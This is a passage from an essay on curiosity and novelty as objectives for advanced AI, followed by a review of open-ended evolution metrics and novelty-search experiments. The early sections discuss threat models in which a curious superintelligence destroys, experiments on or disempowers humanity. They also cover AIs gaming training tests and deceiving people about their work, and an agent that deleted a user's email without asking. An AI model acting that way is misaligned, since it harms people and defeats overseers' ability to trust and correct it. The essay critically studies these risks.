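Whether a curious AI would protect people also depends on whether it could get the same information another way. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and run simulations from the scans. Most of the simulations would be crude, since it could learn general principles about intelligent life without simulating anyone in detail. Simulations would also let it run experiments that real history doesn't allow, by starting again from any point with one thing changed. If the scans preserve everything the AI wants to know, saving even a tiny amount of matter is a reason to destroy the originals,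 and curiosity gives it no reason to keep them.

### Whether interest would be good for people

Even if the AI keeps people alive in the flesh because they interest it, it might not treat them well. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly as a result. The AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or it might want to compare the two and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group. Human taste gives little reason to expect otherwise, since few novels and films have no conflict.

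Musk's comparison with chimpanzees is less reassuring than he may intend. People have set up reserves for chimpanzees, but scientists have also infected captive ones with hepatitis to study the disease. Curiosity can motivate both watching chimpanzees in the wild and experimenting on them in a laboratory. Where they are protected, it is largely because some people care what happens to them. An AI with no goal except curiosity would lack that concern.

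Giving the AI a love of truth as well doesn't help much. Patel pointed to physicists who made real discoveries under the Nazi and Soviet governments. Musk replied that scientists who can't escape a system will do physics within it without necessarily believing in it. That may be true of some of them, but he still concedes Patel's point that someone can be rigorous about physics while serving a terrible cause.

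### Whether the interest would last

Schmidhuber has also predicted that AIs will take an interest in people. The headline of his interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), presents this as good news. But under his theory, something is interesting only while an observer is still finding shorter descriptions of it. He accepts the implication, saying in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* that AIs will at first be fascinated by life, then lose interest once they understand it and find other AIs more informative.

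In this account, people end up relying on the AI's indifference. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber compares humans to ants, which people find fairly uninteresting but don't set out to exterminate. But people do pave over anthills when they build roads, and ants survive this partly because they are so numerous and widespread. Humans live on one planet and depend on its climate and farmland, so they would have fewer alternatives if an AI damaged these in pursuing its own goals.

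Alexander gives a similar example of fading interest. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

Musk's side can reasonably reply that people keep inventing things, so an AI might never finish understanding them. But the AI would still have to find people more rewarding than its other options, and people may produce novelty slowly. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would experience about 2,700 years for each day of human news. In that time it could run its own experiments, or collect easy rewards from a source such as the key-revealing device.

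### Whether anyone could train such an AI

All of this assumes that the AI is curious in the sense its designers intended, which Alexander doubts anyone could ensure. Reinforcement learning rewards behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior in training. An AI might uncover Mayan cities and send probes to the moons of Neptune, and so pass every test of curiosity, while its actual goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, weighted by how much people care. Once it became powerful enough, it could reach perfect knowledge by emptying the solar system, since no atoms would be left to locate. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children because children would complicate what it is studying.

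Mowshowitz finds the same flaw in Musk's newer wording. An AI that aims to learn where humanity will go could settle the question most easily by ensuring that humanity goes nowhere.

Human curiosity is hard to specify because it is selective. A child may love facts about dinosaurs and hate history homework, and most adults would rather hear gossip about a colleague than learn how many valence electrons carbon has. To build an AI with human curiosity, designers would have to capture these preferences and resolve the conflicts among them. That is much the same task as capturing human values, which Musk's plan was supposed to avoid.

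Patel pressed Musk on a related problem, that AIs learn to cheat on the tests used to train them. Musk replied that physics can't be fooled, because a badly designed rocket will blow up. Patel answered that an AI can get the physics right and still deceive people about what it has done. Musk then talked about building "debuggers" that trace an AI's errors and attempts at deception to their origin. Such tools would be valuable, but they would help with any goal, including kindness, so they aren't a reason to choose curiosity over other goals.

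Alexander thinks it is safer, at least for now, to build an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be maximally curious and then say "Stop!" if it began dissecting people. If curiosity were its fundamental goal, the owner would have no such second chance. He doesn't object to an AI whose goal is to understand the universe, as long as this isn't the entire safety plan.

The curiosity argument therefore suggests only that a curious AI would have some reason not to destroy humanity right away. This reason would be stronger if the AI had plenty of other resources and couldn't copy people. The argument doesn't establish that people would live well, or that the reason would last.

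### Why a good future may need novelty anyway

Novelty still matters. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky (2009) considers sympathy, boredom and consciousness the three human qualities most important to the future, and thinks that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value. A mind that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience available and replay it forever.

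He means that people should tire of some kinds of repetition, not all. Nobody wants to get bored with a basic process like breathing, or with a general habit like changing their mind when the evidence changes. The repetition that bothers people lies between these extremes, such as playing the same level of a video game forever. In such activities they want a steady supply of things that teach them something new, which recoloring the game's pixels doesn't provide.

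Every agent has to try new options to find good ones, but Yudkowsky argues that this exploration is only a means to an end, so an intelligent agent need not get bored as people do. Suppose an agent's favorite game gives it 10 points a day, while an untried game has a 1 in 10 chance of giving 12 points a day and otherwise gives nothing. A day spent on the new game yields 1.2 points on average, which is 8.8 fewer than the favorite. If the new game turns out to be better, the agent gains 2 extra points on every later day, so the expected gain before the trial is 0.2 points per later day. The trial is therefore worthwhile if more than 44 days remain afterward. But once the agent has found a 12-point game and has no prospect of a better one, it will play that game every day, even with a million days left, whereas a person would want a change.

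An agent's goal can be monotonous even if its methods keep changing. The real world may well be far too large for an agent to run out of methods to try, and competition and changing conditions may well keep it exploring. Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips. It could do ingenious research on mining and metallurgy for a very long time, all to produce more of the same paperclips.

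Some readers of the essay disputed that novelty is valuable. One argued that many people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way for years, and that they want a new car mainly as a sign of status. Another saw nothing wrong with settling for pure, unchanging pleasure once everyone had met their obligations to others. Anyone who thinks that only pleasure matters can accept repeating the best moment forever, and thought experiments alone are unlikely to change their mind. Evidence about how much novelty people want can address only part of this dispute.

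Yudkowsky imagines aliens for whom a slightly different shade of pixel is enough to make a game new. By their own standards they lead varied lives, but to a human observer they do the same thing over and over. A novelty measure that is too sensitive to small differences would score such lives highly. He also imagines aliens who bore more easily than people do and never play any game long enough to get good at it. So even someone who agrees that novelty is essential has to say which differences count and how much change is enough.

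The claim that a good future needs novelty is compatible with the claim that novelty is a bad sole objective, because a thing can be necessary without being sufficient. A product like the one Kim and Runco use for creativity makes this easy to see. Let $N$, $S$ and $C$ be scores between 0 and 1 for a future's novelty, sympathy and consciousness, and let its value be

$$V = N \times S \times C$$

Yudkowsky gives no formula, and this one slightly exaggerates his claim. If either $N$ or $S$ is zero, the formula makes the value zero no matter how high the other is, whereas he says only that most of the value would be lost. Suppose an optimizer doubles $N$ from 0.5 to 1, and in the process $S$ falls from 0.8 to 0.1 while $C$ stays at 1. The novelty score reaches its maximum, but the value drops from 0.4 to 0.1.

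Yudkowsky's position therefore counts against both Musk's plan and a future without boredom. A maximally curious AI might have something like the human desire for novelty, but Musk's argument gives no reason to expect it to be sympathetic.

### New cures and new pathogens

Trivial novelty wastes resources, and other novelty, such as a new pathogen, can be dangerous. If a program scores each molecule by how much it differs from the ones already found, a poison and a medicine that are equally unusual get the same score. Strengthening the search makes the program better at finding both.

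Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, who had worked on open-ended algorithms, raised this problem early in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). They compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they tell one another. The free society would probably make much more progress, but it might also publish better ways to build biological or nuclear weapons. The comparison is a metaphor, and they say it is unclear how to design a system that gets most of the benefit with little of the risk.

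They trace the difficulty to the designer's indirect control over an open-ended search. The designer has an ideal objective, such as useful inventions that harm nobody. In ordinary machine learning, the algorithm usually optimizes a direct translation of this objective, such as accuracy for an image classifier. In an open-ended search, the designer instead rewards something that might encourage creativity, such as surviving or being different, and hopes that some of the results will be good. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also develop goals of their own. For example, evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but humans want food, sex and many other things, and use birth control.

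Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth, including justice and love, results from people going beyond what evolution selected them for. They hope an open-ended process might likewise produce agents that come to care about more than novelty. But agents free to outgrow a bad incentive can also drift away from a good one. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and leave open whether such agents would end up respecting people, which they suggest may depend partly on whether there are moral truths to discover. The evidence they cite from biology is also mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but an attempt to increase honey production gave rise to "killer bees".

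Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2025) are more definite in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They use Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, under which an observer who stops learning will always face less predictable artifacts later. If an open-ended system makes scientific discoveries, a safety check on this year's discoveries may therefore reveal little about later ones, which could include a dangerous biological agent.

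This is a good argument against relying on a single safety test, but something unpredictable isn't necessarily dangerous. A growing list of random keys, for example, is unpredictable forever and harms nobody. The definitions of novelty and learnability don't determine how much harm an artifact $A$ does, so Sheth and colleagues have to introduce a separate function for it, $h(A)$, which someone still has to specify.

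Their examples are weaker than their argument. In one, an AI agent began deleting a user's email after it lost an earlier instruction to ask first. The agent was doing an ordinary task, so the incident is evidence about long-running agents and has little to do with seeking novelty. They also claim that safety, speed and novelty form a trilemma, in which improving any two must worsen the third. This is plausible for many systems, but they don't derive it, and better tools for checking results could presumably improve safety without slowing anything down.

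Sheth and colleagues would give open-ended research more freedom in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery. They also acknowledge that open-ended methods can improve safety by finding unusual ways to make other AI systems fail. One of their proposals for riskier fields is to keep the search close to behavior already known to be safe. This gives up some of the novelty the search was meant to find, and closeness is only a proxy for safety because small changes can be dangerous. For example, a few mutations can make a virus much more contagious.

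## Measurements of artificial evolution, and toy models that pass the tests

Nobody can yet observe what a superintelligence finds interesting, but researchers have been evolving artificial organisms in computers for decades. It is surprisingly hard to tell whether this evolution is still producing anything significant, because the genomes keep mutating for as long as the program runs. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised evolutionary activity statistics in the early 1990s so that researchers could rely on numbers rather than impressions.

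### Counting what lasts

To use the statistics, a researcher first decides what the components of the system are. They might be genes, entire genomes or species. Every component gets a counter, which goes up by one in each time step in which the component exists. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, write this as

$$a_i(t) = \sum_{k \le t} \Delta_i(k), \qquad \Delta_i(k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if component } i \text{ exists at time } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

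The activity $a_i(t)$ of a living component is therefore its age, and a component that has died out no longer counts. The reasoning is that useful innovations tend to persist, because organisms with them leave more descendants.

The diversity $D(t)$ is the number of components that exist at time $t$, and the mean cumulative activity is their average age:

$$\bar{A}_{cum}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_i a_i(t)$$

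New activity covers the components that have only just lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful. Bedau and colleagues add up the activities that fall within a narrow band around a threshold age $a_0$, and divide by the diversity. Maley (1999), in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, shrinks the band to the threshold itself:

$$A_{new}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_{i:\, a_i(t) = a_0} a_i(t)$$

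Suppose four components are alive, aged 1, 3, 5 and 9, and the threshold is 5. The diversity is 4. The ages add up to 18, so the mean activity is 4.5. Only the component aged 5 is at the threshold, so the new activity is 5/4, or 1.25. The component aged 9 no longer counts as new because it crossed the threshold four steps ago. The components aged 1 and 3 don't count yet because they may still turn out to be failures.

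Because new activity is divided by diversity, it can fall even when a system keeps adding components at a steady rate. If a museum acquires one exhibit a day and never gets rid of any, then on day 1,000 exactly one exhibit is five days old, so the new activity is 5/1,000. It keeps falling toward zero as the collection grows. A system whose diversity is growing can keep its new activity up only by adding components in proportion to the number it already has.

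### The neutral shadow

Some components last through luck, so the threshold needs to be an age that luck alone would rarely produce. Bedau and colleagues set this threshold by running a neutral shadow alongside the real system. Whenever an organism is born in the real system, a randomly chosen member of the shadow population reproduces, and whenever one dies, a random shadow member dies too. Both have the same mutation rate. Shadow organisms have a genotype and a date of birth, but they don't eat, fight or meet one another, and nothing in their genotype can help them survive.

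The researcher then compares the age distributions of components in the two populations. Young components make up a larger share of the total in the shadow than in the real system, and old components make up a smaller share. The threshold is the age at which the two distributions cross. In one run of an artificial world called Echo, they crossed at about 210,000 time steps, and Bedau and colleagues counted components aged between 170,000 and 250,000 steps as new.

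The shadow is a useful control because newness alone is easy to produce. In Echo the shadow often had *more* genotypes than the real system, since natural selection removes bad genotypes and random selection doesn't. When Bedau and colleagues raised Echo's mutation rate almost to its maximum, nearly every child had its own genotype and diversity stayed very high. But the real system and its shadow then behaved almost identically, so they found no adaptive activity after subtracting the shadow's activity. The shadow comparison therefore has an advantage over entropy and Kolmogorov complexity, which are both highest for noise.

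### Life on Earth passes, and Echo doesn't

Bedau and colleagues call a statistic $f(t)$ unbounded if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{\sup f(t)}{t} > 0$$

Under this definition, a quantity that grows like the logarithm of time counts as bounded, even though it never reaches a ceiling, because its growth keeps slowing. A statistic is "positive" if its long-run average stays above zero. They use these definitions to sort evolving systems into three classes, after correcting for the shadow where there is one.

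| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | neutral shadows; Echo with almost no mutation |
| 2. Bounded adaptive activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3. Unbounded adaptive activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

John Holland's Echo was a promising candidate for class 3, the top class. Each agent has strings of letters that determine which other agents it fights, trades with or mates with, and it has to collect enough letters to copy itself. Bedau and colleagues varied the mutation rate, how often agents interacted and the resources they needed to stay alive, each across its whole workable range. Diversity always leveled off, so no run reached class 3.

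The data for life on Earth came from two fossil catalogs, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. Despite mass extinctions, the number of families has grown since the Cambrian, new activity has stayed positive, and the average age has leveled off. An earlier paper by Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, found a similar contrast between the fossil record and two other artificial worlds, Evita and Bugs.

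The numbers for Echo and the biosphere are less comparable than they look in the table. Nobody can run a neutral shadow of the Earth, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. They acknowledge that recent rocks contain more fossils than old ones, which could make diversity appear to rise when it didn't. They also had to choose components in advance, so the statistics can't directly register a new kind of component, such as the first multicellular body. Even so, I doubt anyone would argue from these problems that Echo is the equal of the biosphere.

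Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system belonged in class 3 and called building one "among the very highest priorities" of the field. Researchers then began to use the test as a target as well as a measure, building systems that might pass it.

### Geb

Alastair Channon's Geb is a world of 20 by 20 squares with room for 400 agents. Each agent has a neural network that grows during its life according to rules in its genome. An agent can turn left or right, move forward, or mate with or kill the agent in front of it. Geb has no fitness function, so an agent's success depends entirely on what the others do. Every run begins with agents whose genome is a single 0.

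In every run, the first species to dominate consisted of agents that turned in circles while trying to mate and kill at the same time. "Rebels" then evolved that could turn to face the circlers and hold their aim. Channon found it very hard to work out what evolved later, and could say little more than that the later agents shared some features with the earlier ones and differed in others.

In 2001 Channon reported in *Passing the ALife test* that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass, "autonomous" meaning that people don't intervene while it runs. He used fragments of the growth rules that were actually in use as components. A typical run lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million births. New activity stayed positive and mean activity kept rising, both well above the shadow's.

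Geb passed in a different way from the fossil record. In the fossil record, the number of families grew while their average age leveled off. In Geb, the average age of fragments grew while their number leveled off. That leveling off was inevitable with so few agents and such small networks. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this possibility in a footnote but had never observed it, and Channon added it to class 3 as a separate row.

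Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006) describes two faults in the test his system had passed. First, a single immortal component can raise the mean forever. If there are 50 components and one of them never dies, then after $t$ steps the mean is at least $t/50$, however short-lived the other 49 are. Channon therefore looks at the median as well. Second, the shadow drifts. After a million steps of random selection, its genomes have little in common with those of the real population, so it no longer shows what chance alone would have done to the real population's components.

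His remedy is to reset the shadow every 1,000 steps, so that it becomes an exact copy of the real population and then evolves at random until the next reset. He also corrects the score of each component separately:

$$\Delta_i^N(t) = \Delta_i^R(t) - \Delta_i^S(t)$$

Here $\Delta_i^R$ is 1 if the component exists in the real run and $\Delta_i^S$ is 1 if it exists in the shadow. A component's score doesn't change when it survives in both. The score rises by one when the component survives in the real run after chance has eliminated it from the shadow, and falls by one when it survives only in the shadow. A useless component's score is as likely to drift down as up, so the lowest score in a run indicates how high a useless component could score by luck. In Geb no score fell below −30, so Channon treated a component as adaptive once it reached +30.

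Typical runs of Geb passed this harder test too, with an unbounded median. In three of the 20 runs the population effectively went extinct, and in two it stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes this to the small size of the world. In 2001 he had called his results inconclusive, and even after the revision he said only that there was reason to believe evolution in Geb was unbounded. His caution is appropriate, because he designed the system, chose the components after trying another definition, and revised the test himself.

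### Whether a dull system could pass the revised test

The median is harder to inflate than the mean, but it can still be inflated. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues point out in *The MODES Toolbox* that if selection keeps just over half of the components unchanged, the median will rise forever no matter what the rest do.

This suggests how a dull system could pass the tests. Suppose a population has five genes. Three do jobs that are always necessary, and two encode passwords that the world changes every 10,000 steps. The population never produces anything new except passwords. The median gene is always a permanent one, so the median age keeps rising. Each new password supplies new activity, provided it lasts long enough to count as adaptive.

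A real run might go less smoothly, since short-lived mutants would add to the list of components and lower the median. The experimental evidence also favors the test. Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024) describes how Stout and Spector tried in 2005 to get systems that were clearly not lifelike to pass it. They tried random drift, fixed fitness functions, and fitness functions that changed at regular intervals, but none of these systems passed. A fixed goal eventually stops requiring anything new, while a changing goal makes old adaptations useless before they can accumulate much age. Stout and Spector concluded that a system needs a goal that always requires something more without making earlier progress worthless, and they doubted that any simple fitness function could provide one.

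As of 2024, Channon still counted Geb as the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the tests. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) mention a newer system, Genelife, in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*. New activity in Genelife stays positive under several settings, but that is only one of the conditions for passing.

Passing the tests also does not guarantee that agents will become very complex. Channon later found that the complexity of Geb's agents, measured by the number of active genes, grows only with the logarithm of the size of the world. If that trend continued, increasing the population limit from 6,400 agents to 6.4 quadrillion would produce agents with fewer than 60 active genes, whereas a roundworm has about 20,000 protein-coding genes. This fits the impression of the observers who felt that Geb fell far short of nature.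 Channon advises researchers to look at what has evolved as well as the metrics, though he admits that Geb makes this difficult.

### The Tree of Life Simulation

De Pinho and Sinapayen applied the same procedure to the Tree of Life Simulation, the grid world in which 8 of 20 runs passed the basic test and none passed the stricter one. Random agents keep appearing in the middle of a 50-by-50 grid. Most die without reproducing, but within a few hundred time steps some clone themselves, and their descendants fill the grid.

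Each value of a heritable trait counts as a gene, so a speed of 3 is one gene and a speed of 4 is another. Because the traits have no upper limit, the supply of possible genes is endless. An agent that can store 501 units of energy carries a different gene from one that can store 500, but this novelty is trivial.

Each run lasted 2 million steps. Before any correction for luck, total activity (the sum of all the ages) looked unbounded in the 8 runs that passed the basic test, bounded in 4 others and unclear in the remaining 8. Once de Pinho and Sinapayen subtracted a regularly reset shadow, total and median activity were bounded in every run and even fell below zero, and new activity was almost always zero. The correction worked here, since it kept an endless supply of slightly different numbers from counting as unbounded activity.

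They classified the curves by eye, as most researchers have done, but recommend that others use a more systematic method. Because eight runs were unclear, the share that pass the basic test could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on who classifies them. Dolson and colleagues suggest fitting several mathematical curves to the data and checking whether the best fit has an upper bound. This would make the judgment repeatable, though a finite run can never establish what happens in the limit.

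The result also depends on the choice of components. De Pinho and Sinapayen think the simulation might pass if the components were individuals or species instead of genes. If it did, it would be open-ended at one level of description but not at another, which Bedau and colleagues accept can happen.

### Maley's Urmodels

Maley took up the challenge by looking for the simplest system that would pass the tests. He built four "Urmodels", in which species live on a grid of 256 by 256 cells and each species is a string of 32 bits.

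Urmodel 1 starts with one species in the central cell. At each step, every occupied cell copies its species into any empty cells next to it, with one bit flipped in each copy. Maley stops the program when half the grid is full. Diversity grows steadily, but no species has an advantage over any other, so the system behaves exactly like its shadow and fails.

In Urmodel 2, neighboring species compete for cells, and the one that differs most from its rivals wins. This rule comes close to rewarding novelty directly, but the model also fails. Diversity grows, but new activity appears to decline toward zero. Maley explains that selection in this model favors new genotypes over existing ones, so the winners don't last much longer than they would by chance. Activity statistics give higher scores to things that last, and a system that always selects for difference may produce few of them.

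Maley says that Urmodel 3 passes the tests. He first fills the grid with "hosts", whose strings never change. A parasite then spreads from cell to cell, and its fitness is the number of its bits that match the host's. The first parasite matches none of the 32 bits. One copy in ten has a flipped bit, and a new parasite displaces a neighboring one if it matches that neighbor's host at least as well. Cells that no parasite has ever occupied are harder to invade, which slows the spread. Diversity and mean activity both grow with no sign of stopping, and new activity is positive and rising. In Urmodel 4 the hosts evolve too, and do better the less they match their parasites. Maley says that this model also passes.

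Despite the model's success, Maley writes that "no one would be satisfied with Urmodel 3" as an open-ended system. Its products would never surprise anyone, because the best a parasite can do is become a copy of its host's string, and the program has written all of those strings before the first parasite appears. Maley compares a puddle of multicolored algae with a rain forest. Both are diverse, but people admire the forest largely for its complexity, which the statistics don't measure.

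Channon denies that either model passes. New activity in Urmodel 3 and mean activity in Urmodel 4 are both lower than in the shadow. He also objects that Maley examined the models only while they were still growing into empty space.

Channon's objection about the shadow is right for the results Maley published. Maley concedes that Urmodel 3 stays below its shadow for the whole run, but expects the lines to cross later because the model's is rising and the shadow's is falling. That is a reasonable guess, but he had to stop the program too early to test it. Channon's objection about growth is weaker, because it may apply to the biosphere too. Maley argues that life on Earth is still expanding, since most of the sunlight reaching the planet goes unused, and that the number of atoms must eventually limit its diversity. Channon agrees in his 2024 paper that nature's diversity has a ceiling and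 may not have reached it yet.

Dolson and colleagues, citing Maley, say it is relatively easy to build a system that reaches the top class without being open-ended in any sense people care about. I think this claim is too strong, given Channon's objection. The Urmodels are good evidence that diversity and average age can increase for boring reasons. They don't show that a boring system can pass the full test, let alone the version with a resetting shadow.

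### Left, right and forward

In 2019 Arend Hintze published a model in which each agent starts at the center of a grid and follows a path set by its genome, a string of the instructions left, right and forward. An agent earns points for every square it crosses, but a square is worth less the more agents have crossed it, so agents score higher by going where others don't.

Hintze measured the complexity of a genome by its size after compression with Zlib, a standard program for shrinking files. He measured diversity by taking one random genome from each experiment and counting the single-letter changes needed to turn one into another. Both kept growing, and complexity grew exponentially. Hintze argued that the model met every requirement for open-ended evolution that others had proposed. Yet its agents only wandered around a grid, and he found their behavior underwhelming.

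Compressed size is a rough, computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, so a genome can score well just by being long and patternless. The diversity measure has a similar problem, since genomes in separate experiments will diverge if they get longer in unrelated ways.

Hintze concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity better and stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. Taylor disagrees in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (2020). He says that Tierra produced complex and diverse programs early on, and that the field began with the puzzle of why innovation then stopped, which a better definition of complexity wouldn't solve.

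Taylor also thinks that Hintze's model produces only exploratory novelty, the least interesting of the three kinds he distinguishes. An existing description of the system already covers exploratory novelty. Expansive novelty requires an addition to that description, and transformational novelty requires new concepts. Channon gives examples from a similar scheme by Banzhaf and colleagues. In that scheme, flipping a bit in a genome is only a variation, adding a new species to an ecosystem changes the model, and solitary organisms joining into colonies changes the concepts used to build the model.

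Hintze's agents can't get beyond exploration because each gene directly encodes a move. Their world has no physics that could give a familiar gene an unfamiliar effect, so no discovery opens up a new range of possibilities. Taylor contrasts this with experiments in which agents evolve or learn in simulated physical worlds, where what a body or an object can do isn't specified in advance.

This convincingly explains why the model is dull, and it captures something that compressed size misses. But Taylor's categories concern how much a novelty changes the description of a system, and a large change needn't be welcome. The cells of a tumor in one Tasmanian devil became a parasite that spreads through bites and has killed most of the species. A cancer that outlives its host and evolves as a separate organism is arguably a much deeper novelty than another species of beetle.

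### The MODES toolbox

Dolson and colleagues think that the yes-or-no question of whether a system is open-ended has been mostly unproductive. Their toolbox gives four separate scores. *Change* is the number of genomes that weren't present at the last check, and *novelty* is the number that have never appeared before. *Complexity* is the largest number of positions in any one genome that affect its fitness, and *ecology* is the Shannon entropy of the mix of types in the population. All four exclude lineages that die out within a set number of generations. This filter is easier to implement than a shadow, but Channon objects that it lets through lineages that lasted by luck.

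They tested the scores on strings of 20 bits with a fixed fitness function, comparing a baseline with eight variations, including longer genomes, larger and smaller populations, an environment that switched back and forth, and a penalty for resembling other members of the population. Only a higher mutation rate reliably produced more novelty at the end of the run, partly because it let lineages with no particular advantage survive long enough to get through the filter. It also lowered the complexity score. The penalty for resemblance increased change but not novelty, apparently because the population kept cycling through genomes it had already tried.

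Maximizing the novelty score in this system would therefore mean raising the rate of copying errors, which would produce simpler organisms. Researchers can see this loss of complexity when they compare all four scores, which is a good reason to report several, but an optimizer given only the novelty score would not be penalized for it.

### Whether any of the statistics has a term for worth

None of these measurements measures the value of what evolves. An activity counter goes up because a component exists, whatever that component is. Replacing the four components in the worked example with any others aged 1, 3, 5 and 9 would leave every number the same. If a strain of bacteria acquires a gene for antibiotic resistance, the gene spreads and persists because it is useful to the bacteria. The gene would add to new activity, and no shadow would remove it. The MODES scores also count and compare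 genomes without regard to their value.

For the purposes of his procedure, Channon defines an "interesting" new kind of entity as one that contains a newly adaptive component. He notes that this leaves out anything interesting that gives no entity an advantage. For example, a peculiar melody in a simulated bird's song would count only if it helped the bird.

Requiring components to be adaptive makes these statistics harder to satisfy with junk than a pure novelty score. Random strings fail, and so did the endless supply of trait values in the Tree of Life Simulation. But adaptive components only have to survive in their own world, and whether that has anything to do with human values depends on what does the selecting, which in Geb is agents that are good at killing and mating.

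Bedau and colleagues suspected that the global economy might also belong in class 3, and researchers have since applied activity statistics to patents. People decide much of what lasts in these systems, and an invention that stays in use for decades has usually been useful to someone. A high score would therefore be better evidence of value there than in Geb, but still far from proof, since chain letters and tax loopholes can also last for decades.

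## Experiments with novelty search

Novelty search rewards new behavior directly, unlike the systems that evolutionary activity statistics describe, in which organisms reproduce because they survive. Researchers usually test it on tasks with a known solution, such as getting a robot through a maze, so they can count how often it finds something useful.

### How the algorithm works

The designer starts by choosing a behavior space, the features by which the algorithm compares candidates. In their maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by the coordinates where it ended up. Two robots that reached the same corner by different routes therefore counted as the same.

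The algorithm scores a candidate $x$ by its sparseness, which is its average distance from the $k$ candidates most similar to it:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbor of $x$ in the behavior space. Neighbors can come from the current population or from an archive of earlier candidates. The algorithm adds a new candidate to the archive if its sparseness is above a threshold, $\rho_{min}$. High scorers then reproduce, as in any evolutionary algorithm. Because the archive records old behaviors, a candidate that repeats one is unlikely to score high.

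### Mazes with a tempting dead end

Lehman and Stanley's robots had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. A neural network turned these readings into movements. Evolution began with small networks and gradually added neurons and connections.

Lehman and Stanley ran this algorithm with different rules for choosing parents. The ordinary "fitness-based" rule favored robots that ended up close to the goal, while novelty search favored robots that ended up somewhere new. As a control, they also chose parents at random.

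On a maze of medium difficulty, novelty search and fitness-based search both succeeded in all 40 runs. Novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations (each is one robot's attempt at the maze), while fitness-based search needed 56,334. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs.

The hard maze has a dead end just below the goal. A robot there is very close to the goal in a straight line but has to go a long way back to reach it. Fitness-based search, which rewards closeness to the goal, solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, no better than random selection, which solved it in 4. Novelty search solved it in 39. Once a few robots have stopped in the dead end, others that stop there score poorly, so novelty search favors robots that stop elsewhere.

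The two-legged robots gave a similar result on a harder task. In 15 simulated seconds, robots bred for novelty walked 4.04 meters on average, while those bred for distance walked 2.88 meters. The best robot bred for novelty walked 13.7 meters, and the best bred for distance walked 6.8 meters.

Only the rule for choosing parents differed in these comparisons, so they are good evidence that novelty can help a search. They are weaker evidence about how often it helps, because Lehman and Stanley picked tasks on which they expected an ordinary objective to mislead the search. They also provide little evidence about novelty as an end in itself. Lehman and Stanley note that novelty search can continue long after a robot has reached the goal, producing others that stop in slightly different places, and admit that a human observer would find this underwhelming.

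### The same maze with two walls missing

Lehman and Stanley then removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so that robots could drive out into empty space. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs. Fitness-based search solved it in 2, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The sparseness formula explains why novelty search did so badly. Suppose $k = 2$ and earlier robots have stopped at $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,2)$. A new robot manages to turn a corner and reaches an unexplored corridor at $(6,5)$. Its nearest neighbors are $(3,2)$ and $(2,1)$, so its score is

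$$\frac{\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} + \sqrt{4^2 + 4^2}}{2} \approx \frac{4.2 + 5.7}{2} \approx 5$$

Another robot drives out through the gap and stops at $(40,40)$. It has the same two nearest neighbors, at distances of about 53.0 and 54.5, so it scores about 54. Lehman and Stanley used squared distances, which give a score of 25 to the robot that learned something about corridors and 2,889, over a hundred times as much, to the one that left the maze.

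Once the archive holds two robots that stopped at $(40,40)$, another that stops there scores zero. But one that leaves at a slightly different angle ends up far from them and earns a large reward. The time limit restricts how far robots can drive, which limits the supply of new endpoints, but there is much more empty ground than corridor.

This experiment shows trivial novelty under controlled conditions, since the algorithm and the behavior space stayed the same and only the walls changed. In the closed maze, a robot had to learn to steer around walls before it could end up anywhere new, so novelty was a good stand-in for navigation skill. With the walls gone, the robot could end up somewhere new without that skill. The fitness-based rule also failed almost every time, so the experiment gives no reason to go back to it.

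### Minimal criteria

Lehman and Stanley's remedy, minimal criteria novelty search, sets a candidate's novelty to zero unless the candidate meets some basic standard, and otherwise rewards novelty as before. They took the idea from nature, where organisms can live in vastly different ways as long as they reproduce. If the standard is to stay inside the maze, the robot at $(40,40)$ scores 0 and the robot in the corridor still scores 5. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) reports that minimal criteria can speed up novelty search by using knowledge of the task to shrink the behavior space.

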